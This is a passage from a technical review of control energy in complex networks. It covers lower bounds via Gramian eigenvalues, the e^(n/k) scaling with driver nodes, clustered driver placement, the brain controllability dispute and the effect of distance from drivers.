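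Converting this direction back into node values can change its length when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. The factor κ² accounts for the largest possible change. In a normal network, κ is 1 and the factor disappears. The bound does not use the coordinates with large eigenvalues, so the theorem also applies to unstable networks.

The choice of μ can change the lower bound by many orders of magnitude. One example is a line of 100 nodes in which each node passes 0.3 of its value to itself and to each neighbour at every step. Its largest eigenvalue is just under 0.9, so the simpler formula gives about the same results as in the table. But half of its eigenvalues lie between −0.3 and 0.3, so μ = 0.3 gives n_μ = 50. This choice raises the lower bound from about 2 × 10⁸ to 1.6 × 10⁵¹ for one driver, and from 1.3 to about 14,000 for ten drivers.

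For a fixed number of drivers, the general bound on the energy grows exponentially if κ stays bounded and n_μ grows in proportion to n for some fixed μ. The condition on n_μ seems mild. In workshop slides from 2014, Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that the eigenvalues of many families of networks settle into a fixed distribution as n grows, so a constant share of them falls below any given μ within their range. They give symmetric lines and symmetric random matrices as examples.

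The condition on κ is more restrictive, but a network can be quite asymmetric and still meet it. The journal version gives the example of a line in which links into even-numbered nodes have weight 2/3 and links out of them have weight 1/6. Each connection is four times stronger in one direction, but the stronger direction alternates along the line, so influence has no overall direction. Measuring the even-numbered nodes in units twice as large makes the matrix symmetric, so κ is at most 2 however long the line is, and the bound weakens by a factor of at most four.

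The theorem does not cover the half-weight chain because κ is not defined for it. All the chain's eigenvalues are zero, and it has only one independent eigenvector. Its control energy can therefore depend heavily on the weights, even though they do not affect its eigenvalues. Later work found other one-way networks with a very large κ that a few drivers can steer with little energy.

Some accounts omit this limit. *Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control* (2016) describes the exponential decay of the smallest eigenvalue as typical "irrespective of network structure", and notes that it is visible in an example with only five nodes. The decay may be typical of networks with roughly symmetric links, but the theorem does not show that it is typical of all networks.

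The eigenvector condition number is hard to determine from a wiring diagram. Ballotta and colleagues report a version from 2015 that replaces κ² with an easier quantity to find, the ratio of the largest link weight to the smallest, raised to the power of twice the network's diameter. The diameter is the largest number of links on the shortest path between any two nodes. This version applies to networks that can be made symmetric by rescaling each node's units, including every network with two-way links and no loops.

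The replacement works well in compact networks. With a weight ratio of 10 and a diameter of 6, the factor is 10¹². Even with this factor, the bound shows that one driver needs a worst-case energy of at least 2.4 × 10¹⁷ if half the eigenvalues of a 100-node network are at most 0.5. On a long line, the factor can be so large that the bound is useless. In the alternating line, for example, the weight ratio is 4 and the diameter is n − 1, so the factor is 16^(n−1), whereas the true κ² is at most 4.

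### Where the bound is loose

The bound depends on the number of drivers but not on their positions. In a ring with equal weights, a single driver sends the same signal in both directions, so the two nodes at any given distance from it always have equal values, and no amount of energy can make them differ. Two neighbouring drivers make the ring controllable. The bound is finite in both cases, but with one driver the true worst-case energy is infinite.

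To check how tight the bound is when the drivers are well placed, Pasqualetti and colleagues searched every possible set of drivers in a ring of 20 nodes for the best set of each size. The formula they used, based on the largest eigenvalue, gave a looser bound as the weights increased. This makes sense because the largest eigenvalue describes the others less well as it approaches 1.

The lower bound also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose a 100-node network has a largest eigenvalue of 0.9 with one-second steps, and an engineer models it in steps of a hundredth of a second instead. The largest eigenvalue per step is then about 0.999, and the lower bound for one driver falls from 2.2 × 10⁸ to 0.003. More frequent inputs may lower the true energy, but a bound of 0.003 is too low to show by how much. Baggio, Pasqualetti and Zampieri (2023) avoid this problem in *Energy-Aware Controllability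 of Complex Networks* by giving bounds for continuous time. For networks in which the state always shrinks once the input stops, their bound on the energy still grows exponentially with n/k, at a rate that depends on the strength of the links and the speed of the decay.

The theorem also assumes that the weights are fixed and exactly known, that the network is linear, and that the driver nodes stay the same throughout. It concerns the target state that takes the most energy to reach, so an operator who needs only a few particular states may be able to reach all of them with little energy.

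### Bounded energy requires drivers in proportion to the network

The same inequality can be turned round to ask how many drivers an operator needs in order to keep the worst-case energy below some limit E. Rounding n_μ/k up only makes the requirement stricter, so the theorem implies

E ≥ (1 − μ²) / (κ² μ^(2(n_μ/k−1))).

Taking logarithms and solving for k gives

**k ≥ 2 n_μ ln(1/μ) / [ln E + ln(1/(μ²(1 − μ²))) + 2 ln κ]**.

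If E, μ and κ stay fixed while n_μ grows in proportion to n, the number of drivers k must also grow in proportion to n, even though one driver is often enough to pass Kalman's test.

The journal version works this out for a ring in which each node takes a third of its own value and a third of each neighbour's. The largest eigenvalue is 1, which the simpler formula cannot handle. But at least (n − 1)/2 of the eigenvalues have magnitude 1/3 or less, and κ is 1. With μ = 1/3, the share of driver nodes in a large ring has to be at least

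ln 3 / (ln E + 2.3).

About 12 percent of the nodes must be drivers to keep the worst-case energy at or below 1,000, which means keeping the smallest eigenvalue of W at 0.001 or more. If the energy limit is a million, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶, about 7 percent must be drivers. A ring of 10,000 nodes would thus need roughly 1,200 drivers for the first limit and 700 for the second.

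The required share of drivers depends on the energy limit only through its logarithm, so raising the limit reduces the number of drivers only slightly. A billionfold increase in the limit, from a thousand to a trillion, lowers the required share from 12 percent to just under 4 percent. Conversely, a modest increase in the number of drivers can reduce the required energy by many orders of magnitude. These shares are minimums, and the derivation does not guarantee that they are enough.

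Alternating asymmetry hardly changes the result. For the line with weights of 2/3 and 1/6, the same calculation with κ = 2 gives a minimum share of about 10 percent for an energy of 1,000.

Pasqualetti and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to observing a network through a few sensors. When an observer works out the starting state from later readings, with no input, the relevant matrix is the *observability Gramian*, which gives the sum of the squared readings that each starting state produces. In a symmetric network it equals W if the sensors sit where the drivers would. In the 100-node example with λ = 0.9 and one sensor, some starting state of length one produces readings whose squares add up to less than 5 × 10⁻⁹ over all time. No single reading exceeds 0.00007, which is too small to detect with a sensor accurate to one part in a thousand.

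### Driving the boundaries of clusters

The number of drivers has to grow in proportion to the network. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this is also enough for some networks by constructing a method for placing the drivers and choosing their inputs.

They divide the network into clusters. A *boundary node* is one with a link to a node in another cluster. Every boundary node becomes a driver, and the operator adds more drivers to any cluster that would not otherwise be controllable by itself. All signals between clusters then arrive at driver nodes.

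The input at each driver has two parts. The first cancels the signals arriving from other clusters at that step, so each cluster behaves as if it were isolated. The second steers the cluster to its share of the target by the usual minimum-energy formula. The operator has to invert only the Gramians of the clusters, not that of the whole network.

The cancelling input also uses energy, but this energy is limited if the links between clusters are weak enough and each cluster is stable. The total then depends on the cluster that needs the most energy and on the strength of its connections to the others. Adding more clusters of the same kind does not increase the bound.

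Their example is a ring in which each node passes a sixth of its value to itself and to each neighbour. They divide it into clusters of four and drive both ends of each cluster, so half of all nodes are drivers. Given enough time, the worst-case energy of one isolated cluster is about 36. Cancelling the signals from the two neighbouring clusters multiplies this by at most about 2.5, so the whole ring needs at most about 91, regardless of its size. With only two drivers, by the theorem, the worst-case energy is at least 2 billion for 24 nodes and 2 × 10⁹³ for 240.

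For a worst-case energy of 91 in this ring, the inequality for k requires at least 22 percent of the nodes to be drivers, while the clustered scheme uses 50 percent. For rings of up to 24 nodes, the three researchers found by exhaustive search that no other set with the same number of drivers has a lower worst-case energy, so the placement of the drivers does not explain the difference. Fewer drivers might still be enough to stay below 91, or the inequality may underestimate how many are needed.

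Larger clusters need fewer drivers per node but take more energy to steer. The energy rose when Pasqualetti and colleagues added nodes to a fixed number of clusters. When they instead added more clusters of the same size, the energy stayed constant with drivers at the cluster boundaries, but not with the same number of drivers placed at random.

The scheme suits networks that divide naturally into loosely connected groups. Sun and Motter's random networks, in which each node had about ten neighbours, do not divide this way. If an operator cut such a network into clusters of ten, nearly every node would have a neighbour outside its cluster and would have to be a driver. The cancelling input also requires each cluster's controller to know the current values of the neighbouring boundary nodes and the exact weights of the links from them. The steering input is computed in advance, so a real system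 with noise would need further feedback to correct errors.

To apply the idea to less regular networks, the three used an algorithm that repeatedly splits the cluster that is hardest to control and adds the new boundary nodes to the drivers. They tested it on a standard 118-node test power grid, a model of opinions on an 86-node network and a model of an epidemic on a 105-node network. It gave a lower worst-case energy than placing drivers at random or choosing them by the trace of W, most clearly when there were many drivers. In all three networks, the energy dropped abruptly once the number of drivers passed a certain point, similar to the jump in success rate in Sun and Motter's experiments. The 2014 slides describe random placement more favorably, as a method that "works pretty well", and list both the performance of random placement and the abrupt drop in energy as open problems.

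## 2015 and 2016: cheap directions, expensive directions and the part eigenvalues play

The theorem of 2013 and 2014 gives a lower bound on the energy needed to reach the most demanding target, but leaves open how much the other targets need. In *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015), Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues calculated how the energy varies over all directions of state space. Yan had also led the 2012 study of control energy. The 2015 calculation applies to stable networks with symmetric links, in continuous time and with no time limit for reaching the target.

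### The Gramian in terms of decay rates

In a stable symmetric network with no input, the component of the state along each eigenvector, called a *mode*, decays independently of the others. The eigenvalues of A are −λ₁, −λ₂, …, −λₙ, where λᵢ is the decay rate of mode i. For a network with one driver node, vᵢ is that node's entry in the i-th unit-length eigenvector.

A short unit pulse at the driver gives mode i the value vᵢ, which then decays as vᵢe^(−λᵢt). The Gramian's entry for modes i and j is the integral of the product of the two responses:

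∫ vᵢe^(−λᵢt) vⱼe^(−λⱼt) dt = **vᵢvⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ)**.

With several drivers, vᵢvⱼ becomes a sum of such products, one per driver. *Energy cost for controlling complex networks* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the version with a deadline T, in which each entry is multiplied by 1 − e^(−(λᵢ+λⱼ)T).

If two modes decay at nearly the same rate, their rows in this matrix are nearly proportional, so the matrix is nearly singular. One input can hardly steer two such modes separately, as with the two unlinked nodes that kept 0.5 and 0.49 of their values. Two identical nodes joined by a symmetric link show how much energy this takes. Their eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length one, and the two decay rates differ by twice the link's weight.

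| Decay rates | Link weight | Worst-case energy, one driver | Worst-case energy, two drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 105 | 4 |
| 1 and 1.1 | 0.05 | 3,700 | 2.2 |
| 1 and 1.01 | 0.005 | 325,000 | 2.02 |

Once the gap between the rates is small, making it ten times smaller raises the energy nearly a hundredfold.

For larger networks, the energy has an exact formula, because mathematicians have long known the inverse of a matrix with entries 1/(λᵢ + λⱼ). To bring mode i to length one and leave all the other modes at zero, the operator needs

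(2λᵢ/vᵢ²) × the product, over all other modes j, of [(λᵢ + λⱼ)/(λᵢ − λⱼ)]².

Every factor in the product is greater than 1, and the factors are largest for the modes whose rates are closest to λᵢ. If all the rates lie between a and b, each factor is at least [(b + a)/(b − a)]², which is about 1.49 for rates between 1 and 10. If a larger network's rates stay in that range, more modes are crowded into the range and each adds a factor to the product, so the energy grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

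The actual growth can be much faster than 1.49 per node. Suppose the rates are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, and the driver has an equal share in every mode. The largest energy needed for any single mode is then about 4 million with five nodes and 1.9 × 10¹⁴ with ten.

### From every node driven to one

If every node is a driver, the Gramian entries that link different modes are zero, because the eigenvectors are perpendicular. The remaining entries are 1/(2λᵢ), so steering along mode i takes an energy of 2λᵢ. The worst-case energy is therefore twice the fastest decay rate, however crowded the eigenvalues are.

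In the model networks of Yan and colleagues, each node has a negative self-link that offsets the total weight of its other links and adds a little extra decay, set at 0.25 in the simulations. A hub therefore decays fast, and pushing it away from rest takes the most energy. In many networks, the share of nodes with d links falls roughly as d^(−γ), where γ is unrelated to Sun and Motter's γ. The largest hub then has more links in a larger network, and the worst-case energy grows with the number of nodes n as n^(1/(γ−1)). With γ = 3, a network a hundred times larger needs about ten times as much energy in the worst case.

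Networks without large hubs need even less energy. Preciado and Rahimian (2016), in *Controllability Gramian Spectra of Random Networks*, studied random networks where every node has exactly d links and, again, every node is driven. As the network grows, the worst-case energy approaches 2d + 4√(d−1), which is about 11.7 when each node has three links.

With fewer drivers the picture changes completely. The three results for the worst-case energy are:

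| Driver nodes | Growth of the worst-case energy |
|---|---|
| All n | n^(1/(γ−1)) |
| k of n | e^(n/k) |
| One | eⁿ |

The e in these formulas stands for some constant factor, not necessarily 2.718. The energy grows by this factor with each node, or with each additional node per driver. The factor differs between networks, and researchers did not calculate it exactly until 2022 and 2023.

With one driver, the energies along the Gramian's axes are spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale. If they run from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, about a tenth of them are below 10¹⁰ and half are above 10⁵⁰. Yan and colleagues compared this prediction with nine real networks, including a power grid used for testing, contacts between people at a conference, phone calls between countries and the regions of a cat's cortex. The energies spanned more than a hundred orders of magnitude and followed the prediction reasonably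 well.

They also rewired the real networks at random while keeping each node's number of links. The distribution of energies hardly changed, so clusters and communities seem to have little effect on it. In the 2011 study, the number of driver nodes also hardly changed under this kind of rewiring.

### Bands of energy

Between these extremes, the energies fall into separate bands. Yan and colleagues found two bands when half the nodes were drivers, four when a quarter were and five when a fifth were. The lowest band contains as many directions as there are drivers. Its upper edge barely depends on the number of drivers, so these directions always need fairly little energy. Each further band needs more energy than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so with n nodes, k drivers and n/k bands, the worst-case energy is about e^(n/k).

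The bands plausibly arise because k inputs act directly on only k nodes. To move the network in other directions, the operator has to rely on the links, first those from the drivers to their neighbours, then paths of two links, and so on. Each stage adds at most k new directions and has a weaker effect than the last.

Adding a driver helps most when there are few already, because it then removes the most bands. Tests of this law on six real networks, including the North European power grid, an early map of the Internet and the metabolism of the worm *C. elegans*, agreed closely with the predicted e^(n/k).

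### Which steps are approximations

The matrix with entries 1/(λᵢ + λⱼ) is exact, but Yan and colleagues took several shortcuts to get from it to their laws. They treated the driver's entries vᵢ as a small disturbance that doesn't affect the overall distribution of energies. They estimated the eigenvalues of the remaining matrix from a factorization instead of calculating them. They also assumed that neighbouring decay rates are equally spaced. They justify this assumption for networks whose nodes have similar or extremely unequal numbers of links, but most real networks lie in between. The law for the bands comes from simulations and has no derivation in the main paper.

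The exponential growth itself doesn't depend on these shortcuts. Because no vᵢ exceeds 1, including them can only raise the worst-case energy. The assumption of equal gaps isn't essential either. Beckermann and Townsend (2016), in *On the singular values of matrices with displacement structure*, prove a general theorem that covers the Gramian of any stable symmetric network. If all the decay rates lie between a and b, it implies that the worst-case energy with k drivers is at least

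**(a/2) × e^(c(⌈n/k⌉−1)), where c = π²/ln(4b/a)**.

This result proves the e^(n/k) law as a lower bound and gives an explicit rate. In the model networks, the slowest decay rate is exactly 0.25. If each node's links add up to at most 10, the fastest rate is at most 20.25, so c is at least 1.7. For 100 such nodes, the worst-case energy is at least 3 × 10⁷² with one driver, 590,000 with ten and 115 with 20.

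When a network's hubs grow with its size, b also grows and c slowly falls, so the theorem guarantees slightly less than exponential growth in control energy. The even spread of energies on a logarithmic scale and the gaps between bands have weaker support, because they come from the approximations and from the particular networks the researchers tested.

### The objection that nobody wants the worst direction

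A worst-case control energy of 10⁷² matters only if an operator wants to reach the state that requires it. That state may be an odd combination of node values that no operator would ever choose, in which case the worst case is a poor guide to control in practice.

Even the average energy is at least the worst-case energy divided by n, so in the example with 100 nodes and one driver it is still at least 3 × 10⁷⁰. Most targets need a lot of energy, not just a few extreme ones, because almost every randomly chosen direction has some component along the axis that requires the most. In a large network, about 99 percent of random targets need at least the worst-case energy divided by 10,000n, which is 3 × 10⁶⁶ in this example. Duan and colleagues also use the worst case as a guide to the energy needed for an arbitrary target.

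Some of the targets that take a lot of energy to reach are also easy to describe. There are n targets in which one node ends at 1 and all the others at 0. Their mean energy equals the average over all directions, so reaching at least one of them takes at least 1/n of the worst-case energy.

The counterargument is that operators don't want to reach random states either. Yan and colleagues point out that gene regulation and the control of movement only need to work in a small part of state space. They suggest that directions that take a lot of energy could be useful by keeping a system away from harmful states.

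How far this helps depends on how well the wanted states match the low-energy directions. A component of size c along an axis with energy E adds c²E to the total energy. If E is 10²³, the component has to be smaller than 10⁻¹⁰ to add less than 1,000. The operator can leave out the high-energy components, but the network may then end up far from the wanted state. If ten directions out of 100 are low-energy and the wanted state has no special relation to them, leaving out the other 90 typically means missing by about 95 percent of the intended distance. The rejoinder is therefore strongest for systems in which evolution or an engineer has matched the drivers to the states that matter, and much weaker for an operator who takes over an existing network and wants it to reach new states.

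The same disagreement arose in brain research. In 2015, Gu and colleagues argued that a single region could in theory control a whole brain network. They had computed a smallest Gramian eigenvalue of about 2.5 × 10⁻²³, with an uncertainty larger than the value. In *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2017), Tu, Rocha and colleagues replied that this eigenvalue implies a control energy of about 10²³, so the network is not controllable in practice. In four sets of brain data, they needed about 16 to 28 percent of the regions as drivers.

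Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett (2019), in *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, replied that one region is enough for controllability with almost any choice of link weights, and that a test of the wiring can establish this without computing tiny eigenvalues. They agreed that the energy is "extremely large" and said the 2015 paper had already acknowledged this. They also objected that the required share of regions depends on an arbitrary energy limit. This is fair, but the n/k theorem implies that even a much higher limit would lower the share only modestly. Two of that theorem's three authors, Pasqualetti and Zampieri, took opposite sides in the dispute, which was much more about the word "controllable" than about the energy.

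Betzel, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally controlling the human connectome*, studied transitions between a limited set of states that correspond to known brain systems, instead of all possible transitions. This follows the rejoinder's logic, because they calculated the energy only for transitions that the brain may actually make.

A more recent practice is to cap the energy counted for each direction. *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes* (2026) raises every Gramian eigenvalue below 10⁻⁵ to that value before computing the average energy. This keeps the calculation stable but caps each direction at 100,000. A direction that needs 10²³ counts the same as one that needs a million, so the score mainly reflects how many high-energy directions there are. It can still help to compare sets of drivers, but it doesn't measure the energy needed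 for full control.

### Watching a few nodes

The n/k theorem already implied that some starting states are almost undetectable with only a few sensors. Yan and colleagues worked out how large the resulting errors are. If the readings contain random noise of unit strength, the best estimate of the starting state has variance xᵀW⁻¹x in any direction x, where W is now the observability Gramian. With sensors at the driver nodes of a symmetric network, this variance equals the control energy for x, so with k sensors the largest variance grows as e^(n/k).

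They illustrated this with a network of three nodes and one sensor. They started it 5,000 times from the same state and estimated that state from each noisy sensor record. The errors formed a long, flattened cloud with the shape predicted from the control energies.

In the 100-node example above, ten sensors leave a variance of at least 590,000 in some direction, or a typical error of about 770. Reducing the noise a hundredfold would still leave an error of nearly 8, however long the observer watches. The variances of the 100 node estimates add up to at least the largest variance in any direction, so at least one node's estimate must have a variance of 5,900 or more.

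This result concerns the starting state. In a stable network with no further disturbances, the effect of the starting state fades, so the observer's uncertainty about the present state shrinks over time. That uncertainty remains a problem if new disturbances keep arriving at nodes the observer can't see.

### Clustered eigenvalues without stability

The theorem of 2013 and 2014 needs many eigenvalues to lie well inside the unit circle. In *Eigenvalue clustering, control energy, and logarithmic capacity*, Olshevsky (2015) asked whether clustering is enough to make control energy grow exponentially, wherever the eigenvalues lie. He worked in discrete time and first considered the earliest moment at which full control is possible, which is after ⌈n/k⌉ steps with k drivers.

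The answer depends on the *logarithmic capacity* of the region of the complex plane that contains the eigenvalues. The capacity is the largest possible geometric mean of the distance between two points drawn at random from a unit of mass, over all ways of spreading that mass across the region. It equals the radius for a disk and a quarter of the length for an interval.

Olshevsky proved that if the capacity is below 1, the smallest eigenvalue of W at the first feasible time shrinks exponentially as n/k grows. For one driver in a normal network, this eigenvalue is at most about the capacity raised to the power 2(n−1). For other networks with n independent eigenvectors, the bound also contains the square of the eigenvector condition number, as in the earlier theorem.

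The proof for one driver compares the columns B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B. At the first time step at which full control is possible, there are exactly n columns, and control requires all of them. The difference between the last column and a combination of the earlier ones has the form p(A)B, where p is a polynomial of degree n−1 with leading coefficient 1. If the eigenvalues lie in a region of small capacity, some such polynomial is tiny throughout the region, so the last column is almost a combination of the others.

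If all the eigenvalues of a symmetric network lie between −1 and 1, they occupy an interval of length 2 and capacity 1/2. The best polynomial for this interval gives a worst-case energy of at least 4^(n−2) after n steps, or about 7 × 10¹⁰ for 20 nodes. The same bound holds if the eigenvalues lie between 9 and 11. Every mode of such a network grows about tenfold per step, so small inputs have huge effects, but the modes grow at such similar rates that separating them still takes a lot of energy.

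A disk of radius 1/2 has the same capacity as this interval, although its diameter is half as long, because eigenvalues have more room to spread out in a disk than on a line. The disk result is exact for a one-way ring in which each node passes a share w of its value to the next, so that the eigenvalues lie on a circle of radius w. A single driver then needs a worst-case energy of exactly w^(−2(n−1)) after n steps. With w = 0.9 and 100 nodes, this is about 10⁹. With w = 1, the capacity is 1 and the energy is 1 for a ring of any size.

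The first feasible time is a tight deadline, and more time may reduce the energy a great deal. Olshevsky therefore proved a second bound for symmetric networks that holds for longer deadlines. His example has 10,000 nodes and one driver. At least half of the eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the rest can be anywhere on the real line. After 250,000 steps, the smallest eigenvalue of W is still at most about 10⁻³⁷, so the worst-case energy is at least about 10³⁷. After a million steps, the lower bound on that energy falls to about 6,300. The bound stops being useful as the number of steps approaches the square of the number of eigenvalues between −1 and 1 per driver. He conjectured that the bound is nearly tight, and that some symmetric networks take little energy to steer after roughly n² steps.

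The second bound is most useful when the eigenvalues cluster near 1 or −1, where the earlier theorem is weak. If the 5,000 eigenvalues in the example were spread evenly between −1 and 1, half of them would lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the earlier theorem would put the worst-case energy above 10¹⁵⁰⁰ even with no time limit.

### An older result with a different purpose

Numerical analysts already knew that these eigenvalues fall off quickly. *Eigenvalue Decay Bounds for Solutions of Lyapunov Equations* (Penzl, 2000) proved this for stable symmetric systems with few inputs, and Olshevsky also cites a 2002 paper by Antoulas, Sorensen and Zhou with more general results. They worked on *model reduction*, in which engineers replace a model with thousands of variables by a small one that responds to inputs in nearly the same way.

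The rapid decay of the eigenvalues helps in model reduction, because directions that the inputs barely reach contribute little to the system's response. A Gramian with only a few sizeable eigenvalues also takes far less memory and computing time. One of Penzl's examples is heat flowing along a rod, modelled at 100 points with a single input. The model's fastest decay rate is about 16,000 times its slowest, but the bound of Beckermann and Townsend still implies that at most 18 of the Gramian's 100 eigenvalues exceed a millionth of the largest. An engineer can simulate the rod with those 18 directions, but an operator who wants to set all 100 temperatures independently must also supply the much larger energy that the other 82 require.

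Penzl also noted that such Gramians can be numerically singular even when theory guarantees they are invertible. The same problem stopped Sun and Motter's computer runs more than a decade later.

The same paper shows why symmetry matters so much for all these results. Penzl proved that for any stable system that one input can control, and any chosen Gramian, even one with equal eigenvalues, some system has that Gramian and the same eigenvalues as the original system. Without symmetry or a limit on the eigenvector condition number, the eigenvalues of A therefore place no bound on the control energy.

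Even with perpendicular eigenvectors, the control energy need not be high if the modes oscillate. In another of his examples, 101 variables share one input, and all the modes decay at the same rate but oscillate at different frequencies. When the frequencies are far enough apart, the input can drive each mode at its own frequency, so the Gramian's eigenvalues are nearly equal. *Minimum energy control for complex networks* (2016) likewise finds that nearly oscillatory networks are easier to control than networks whose modes decay quickly.

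## 2015 to 2018: distance from the driver and the number of targets

The 2015 laws relate control energy to the number of nodes and drivers. But two driver sets of the same size, in the same network, can require energies that differ by many orders of magnitude. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers traced much of this difference to how many links separate the drivers from the nodes they have to move. They also found that controlling only some of the nodes can take far less energy than controlling all of them.

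### Few drivers, long chains

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, tested control through the smallest driver set that matching finds. They generated directed random networks and varied the probability that a link points from its less connected node to its more connected one. They chose the starting and target states at random and allowed one unit of time to move between them. They counted a network as controllable in practice if the largest eigenvalue of its Gramian was less than 10¹² times the smallest.

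Networks needed the fewest drivers when the probability was near one half, but few of those networks passed the test. At the worst setting, only about a tenth of random 100-node networks passed when nodes had an average of four links, and almost none passed when they had six or eight.

Control takes more energy with fewer drivers because each driver has to control more nodes, so some nodes are many links away from any driver. Chen and colleagues call the shortest path from a driver to another node a *control chain*. Later papers define the longest control chain as the one that runs to the node farthest from its nearest driver. In ensembles of 10,000 random networks, the average energy was closely related to the energy of a single chain of the same length as the network's longest one. The length of that chain was largely unrelated to the network's diameter.

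Energies varied widely even among networks of the same kind. The chance that the energy exceeded some value E fell as 1/√E, so exceeding a value a hundred times higher was only ten times less likely. Chen and colleagues explain this by noting that chains become exponentially rarer as they get longer, while the energy they require grows exponentially at about twice the rate. The data include only networks that passed the 10¹² test, so they leave out the most demanding cases.

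### Breaking the chains

If the longest chain dominates the energy, an extra driver in the middle of it should greatly reduce the energy. Chen and colleagues found that adding one to a one-way chain cut the energy by nearly seven orders of magnitude. This fits the exact formula for the continuous-time chain with weights of 1, where setting the last node to 1 and the others to zero takes an energy of about 5.8 × 10¹² with seven nodes but only 100,800 with four.

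They also modelled an electrical circuit of seven resistors and seven capacitors, in which the input is a voltage at one end and the state is the capacitor voltages. Adding a second input, a current fed into one of the capacitors, cut the control energy by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The energy dissipated in the circuit, in joules, was roughly similar in size to the control energy, so the term "control energy" is close to literal here.

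*Energy scaling and reduction in controlling complex networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2016) compared adding drivers mid-chain with adding the same number at random. In networks whose longest chain had length 5, mid-chain drivers removed almost all of the energy in nearly 40 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for random drivers.

The 2015 paper also covers 18 real networks from the study that counted driver nodes in 2011. With the drivers from matching alone, 15 of the 18 failed to reach their targets. Chen and colleagues added a driver at every node that had missed its target value, which made 17 of the networks controllable in practice. They then added further drivers in the middle of the longest chains. Six of the networks show how much the results varied:

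| Network | Nodes | Drivers from matching | Drivers after first additions | Energy | Mid-chain drivers added | Energy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust among college students | 32 | 6 | 6 | 7.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3 | 250,000 |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 9 | 36 | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 1 | 4,600 |
| Electronic circuit | 512 | 119 | 200 | 4.1 × 10⁹ | 13 | 3.1 × 10⁶ |
| First protein network | 95 | 48 | 67 | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 7 | 850 |
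| Second protein network | 53 | 13 | 13 | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 2 | 9 × 10⁸ |
| Little Rock food web | 183 | 99 | 135 | 5,400 | 48 | 3,600 |

Most of these networks had few mid-chain drivers, but the drivers added first were often numerous. The prison network went from 9 drivers to 36, more than half its nodes.

Chen and colleagues write that some nodes would miss their targets even with unlimited energy, and conclude that matching generally finds too few drivers. This criticism of the 2011 theory seems unfair. They mention nodes whose only incoming link is from themselves. Matching pairs each of these nodes with itself, but the 2011 method still requires the node to receive a signal from one of the existing inputs. Chen and colleagues connected inputs only to the unmatched nodes. Rounding errors probably explain other failures, as they did in Sun and Motter's experiments.

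A network usually has many equally small driver sets, and part of the energy problem also comes from which one is chosen. Alizadeh, Pósfai and Ghasemi (2023), in *Input node placement restricting the longest control chain in controllability of complex networks*, looked for the smallest driver set that makes a network controllable and keeps every node within a given number of links of a driver. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, and used an approximate algorithm for large networks. In many real networks, choosing different drivers shortened the longest control chains with few or no extra drivers.

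Ballotta and colleagues describe a 2024 study of brain networks with 90 regions, by Alizadeh Darbandi and others, in which the position of a single driver changed the control energy by orders of magnitude. The energy was lowest when the driver was a well-connected region that could reach every other region within three links. It was far higher when the driver was in the auditory or visual cortex, where reaching every region took up to five links. Adding only well-connected regions as drivers was an inefficient way to reduce these distances, because such regions are mostly linked to each other. A mixed set of about 10 percent of the regions put every region within one link of a driver, and reportedly needed about as little energy as driving all 90. This comparison probably uses a less demanding measure than the worst-case energy, because in a stable symmetric network the worst-case energy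 grows exponentially with the number of nodes per driver, which is about ten here.

### One driver and one target on an endless path

Klickstein and Sorrentino (2018), in *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks*, calculated the effect of distance exactly in a simple case. Their network is a path that is infinite in both directions. Two-way links of weight f join neighbours, and every node has a self-link of −p. Node 0 is the driver, and the only target is the node l links away. All other nodes may end at any value, and there is no time limit.

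Without input, each node follows

dx_l/dt = −p x_l + f x_(l−1) + f x_(l+1).

After a short unit pulse at the driver, the target's value at time t is e^(−pt) I_l(2ft). The first factor is the decay at the nodes. The second, I_l, is a *modified Bessel function of the first kind*, which here adds up all the routes the signal can take. A route to the target may include k steps backwards, which makes it l + 2k steps long. There are (l+2k)!/[k!(l+k)!] routes of that length, and each contributes (ft)^(l+2k)/(l+2k)!. Multiplying the two and adding over all k gives

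I_l(2ft) = Σ (ft)^(l+2k) / [k!(l+k)!].

The Gramian entry for the target is the integral of its squared response. With only one target, the minimum energy for moving it by 1 is one over that entry:

**E = 1 / ∫ e^(−2pt) I_l(2ft)² dt**, with the integral running from zero to infinity.

The path is stable if p is greater than 2f. *Control Energy of Lattice Graphs* (2018) extends the calculation to grids of any dimension d, where p has to exceed 2d times the link weight.

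Klickstein and Sorrentino plotted the energy against distance and found that it grows exponentially, and faster for larger p. They gave no closed formula for the growth per link, but a short calculation that is not in their paper supplies one. Suppose the operator holds the input constant until all values settle. Each node then satisfies p x_l = f x_(l−1) + f x_(l+1), and the values shrink by a fixed factor r with each link, where fr² − pr + f = 0. The solution that fades with distance has

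1/r = p/2f + √((p/2f)² − 1).

An oscillating input fades at least as fast as a constant one, so no other signal gets through better. Over long distances, the input therefore has to grow by a factor of 1/r per link, and the energy by its square:

**[p/2f + √((p/2f)² − 1)]²**.

With f = 1, the growth factor is about 47 for p = 7 and about 7 for p = 3. For large p it is close to (p/f)², which agrees with the trend in Klickstein and Sorrentino's plots. As p falls towards 2f, it approaches 1 because the signal hardly fades as it travels.

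Over short distances, each link adds somewhat more than these factors suggest. The exact formula gives the following energies for f = 1:

| Links to the target | Energy, p = 3 | Energy, p = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 1,290 |
| 2 | 650 | 81,000 |
| 3 | 5,300 | 4.5 million |
| 4 | 42,000 | 240 million |
| 5 | 320,000 | 13 billion |

### Real networks and parallel routes

Klickstein and Sorrentino compared the endless path with four finite networks. Three had 300 nodes: a random network in which each pair of nodes had a 1 percent chance of a link, a network with large hubs, and a regular network in which every node had three links. The fourth was the North European power grid. Klickstein and Sorrentino set p so that the largest eigenvalue was −1, and calculated the energy for every pair of driver and target.

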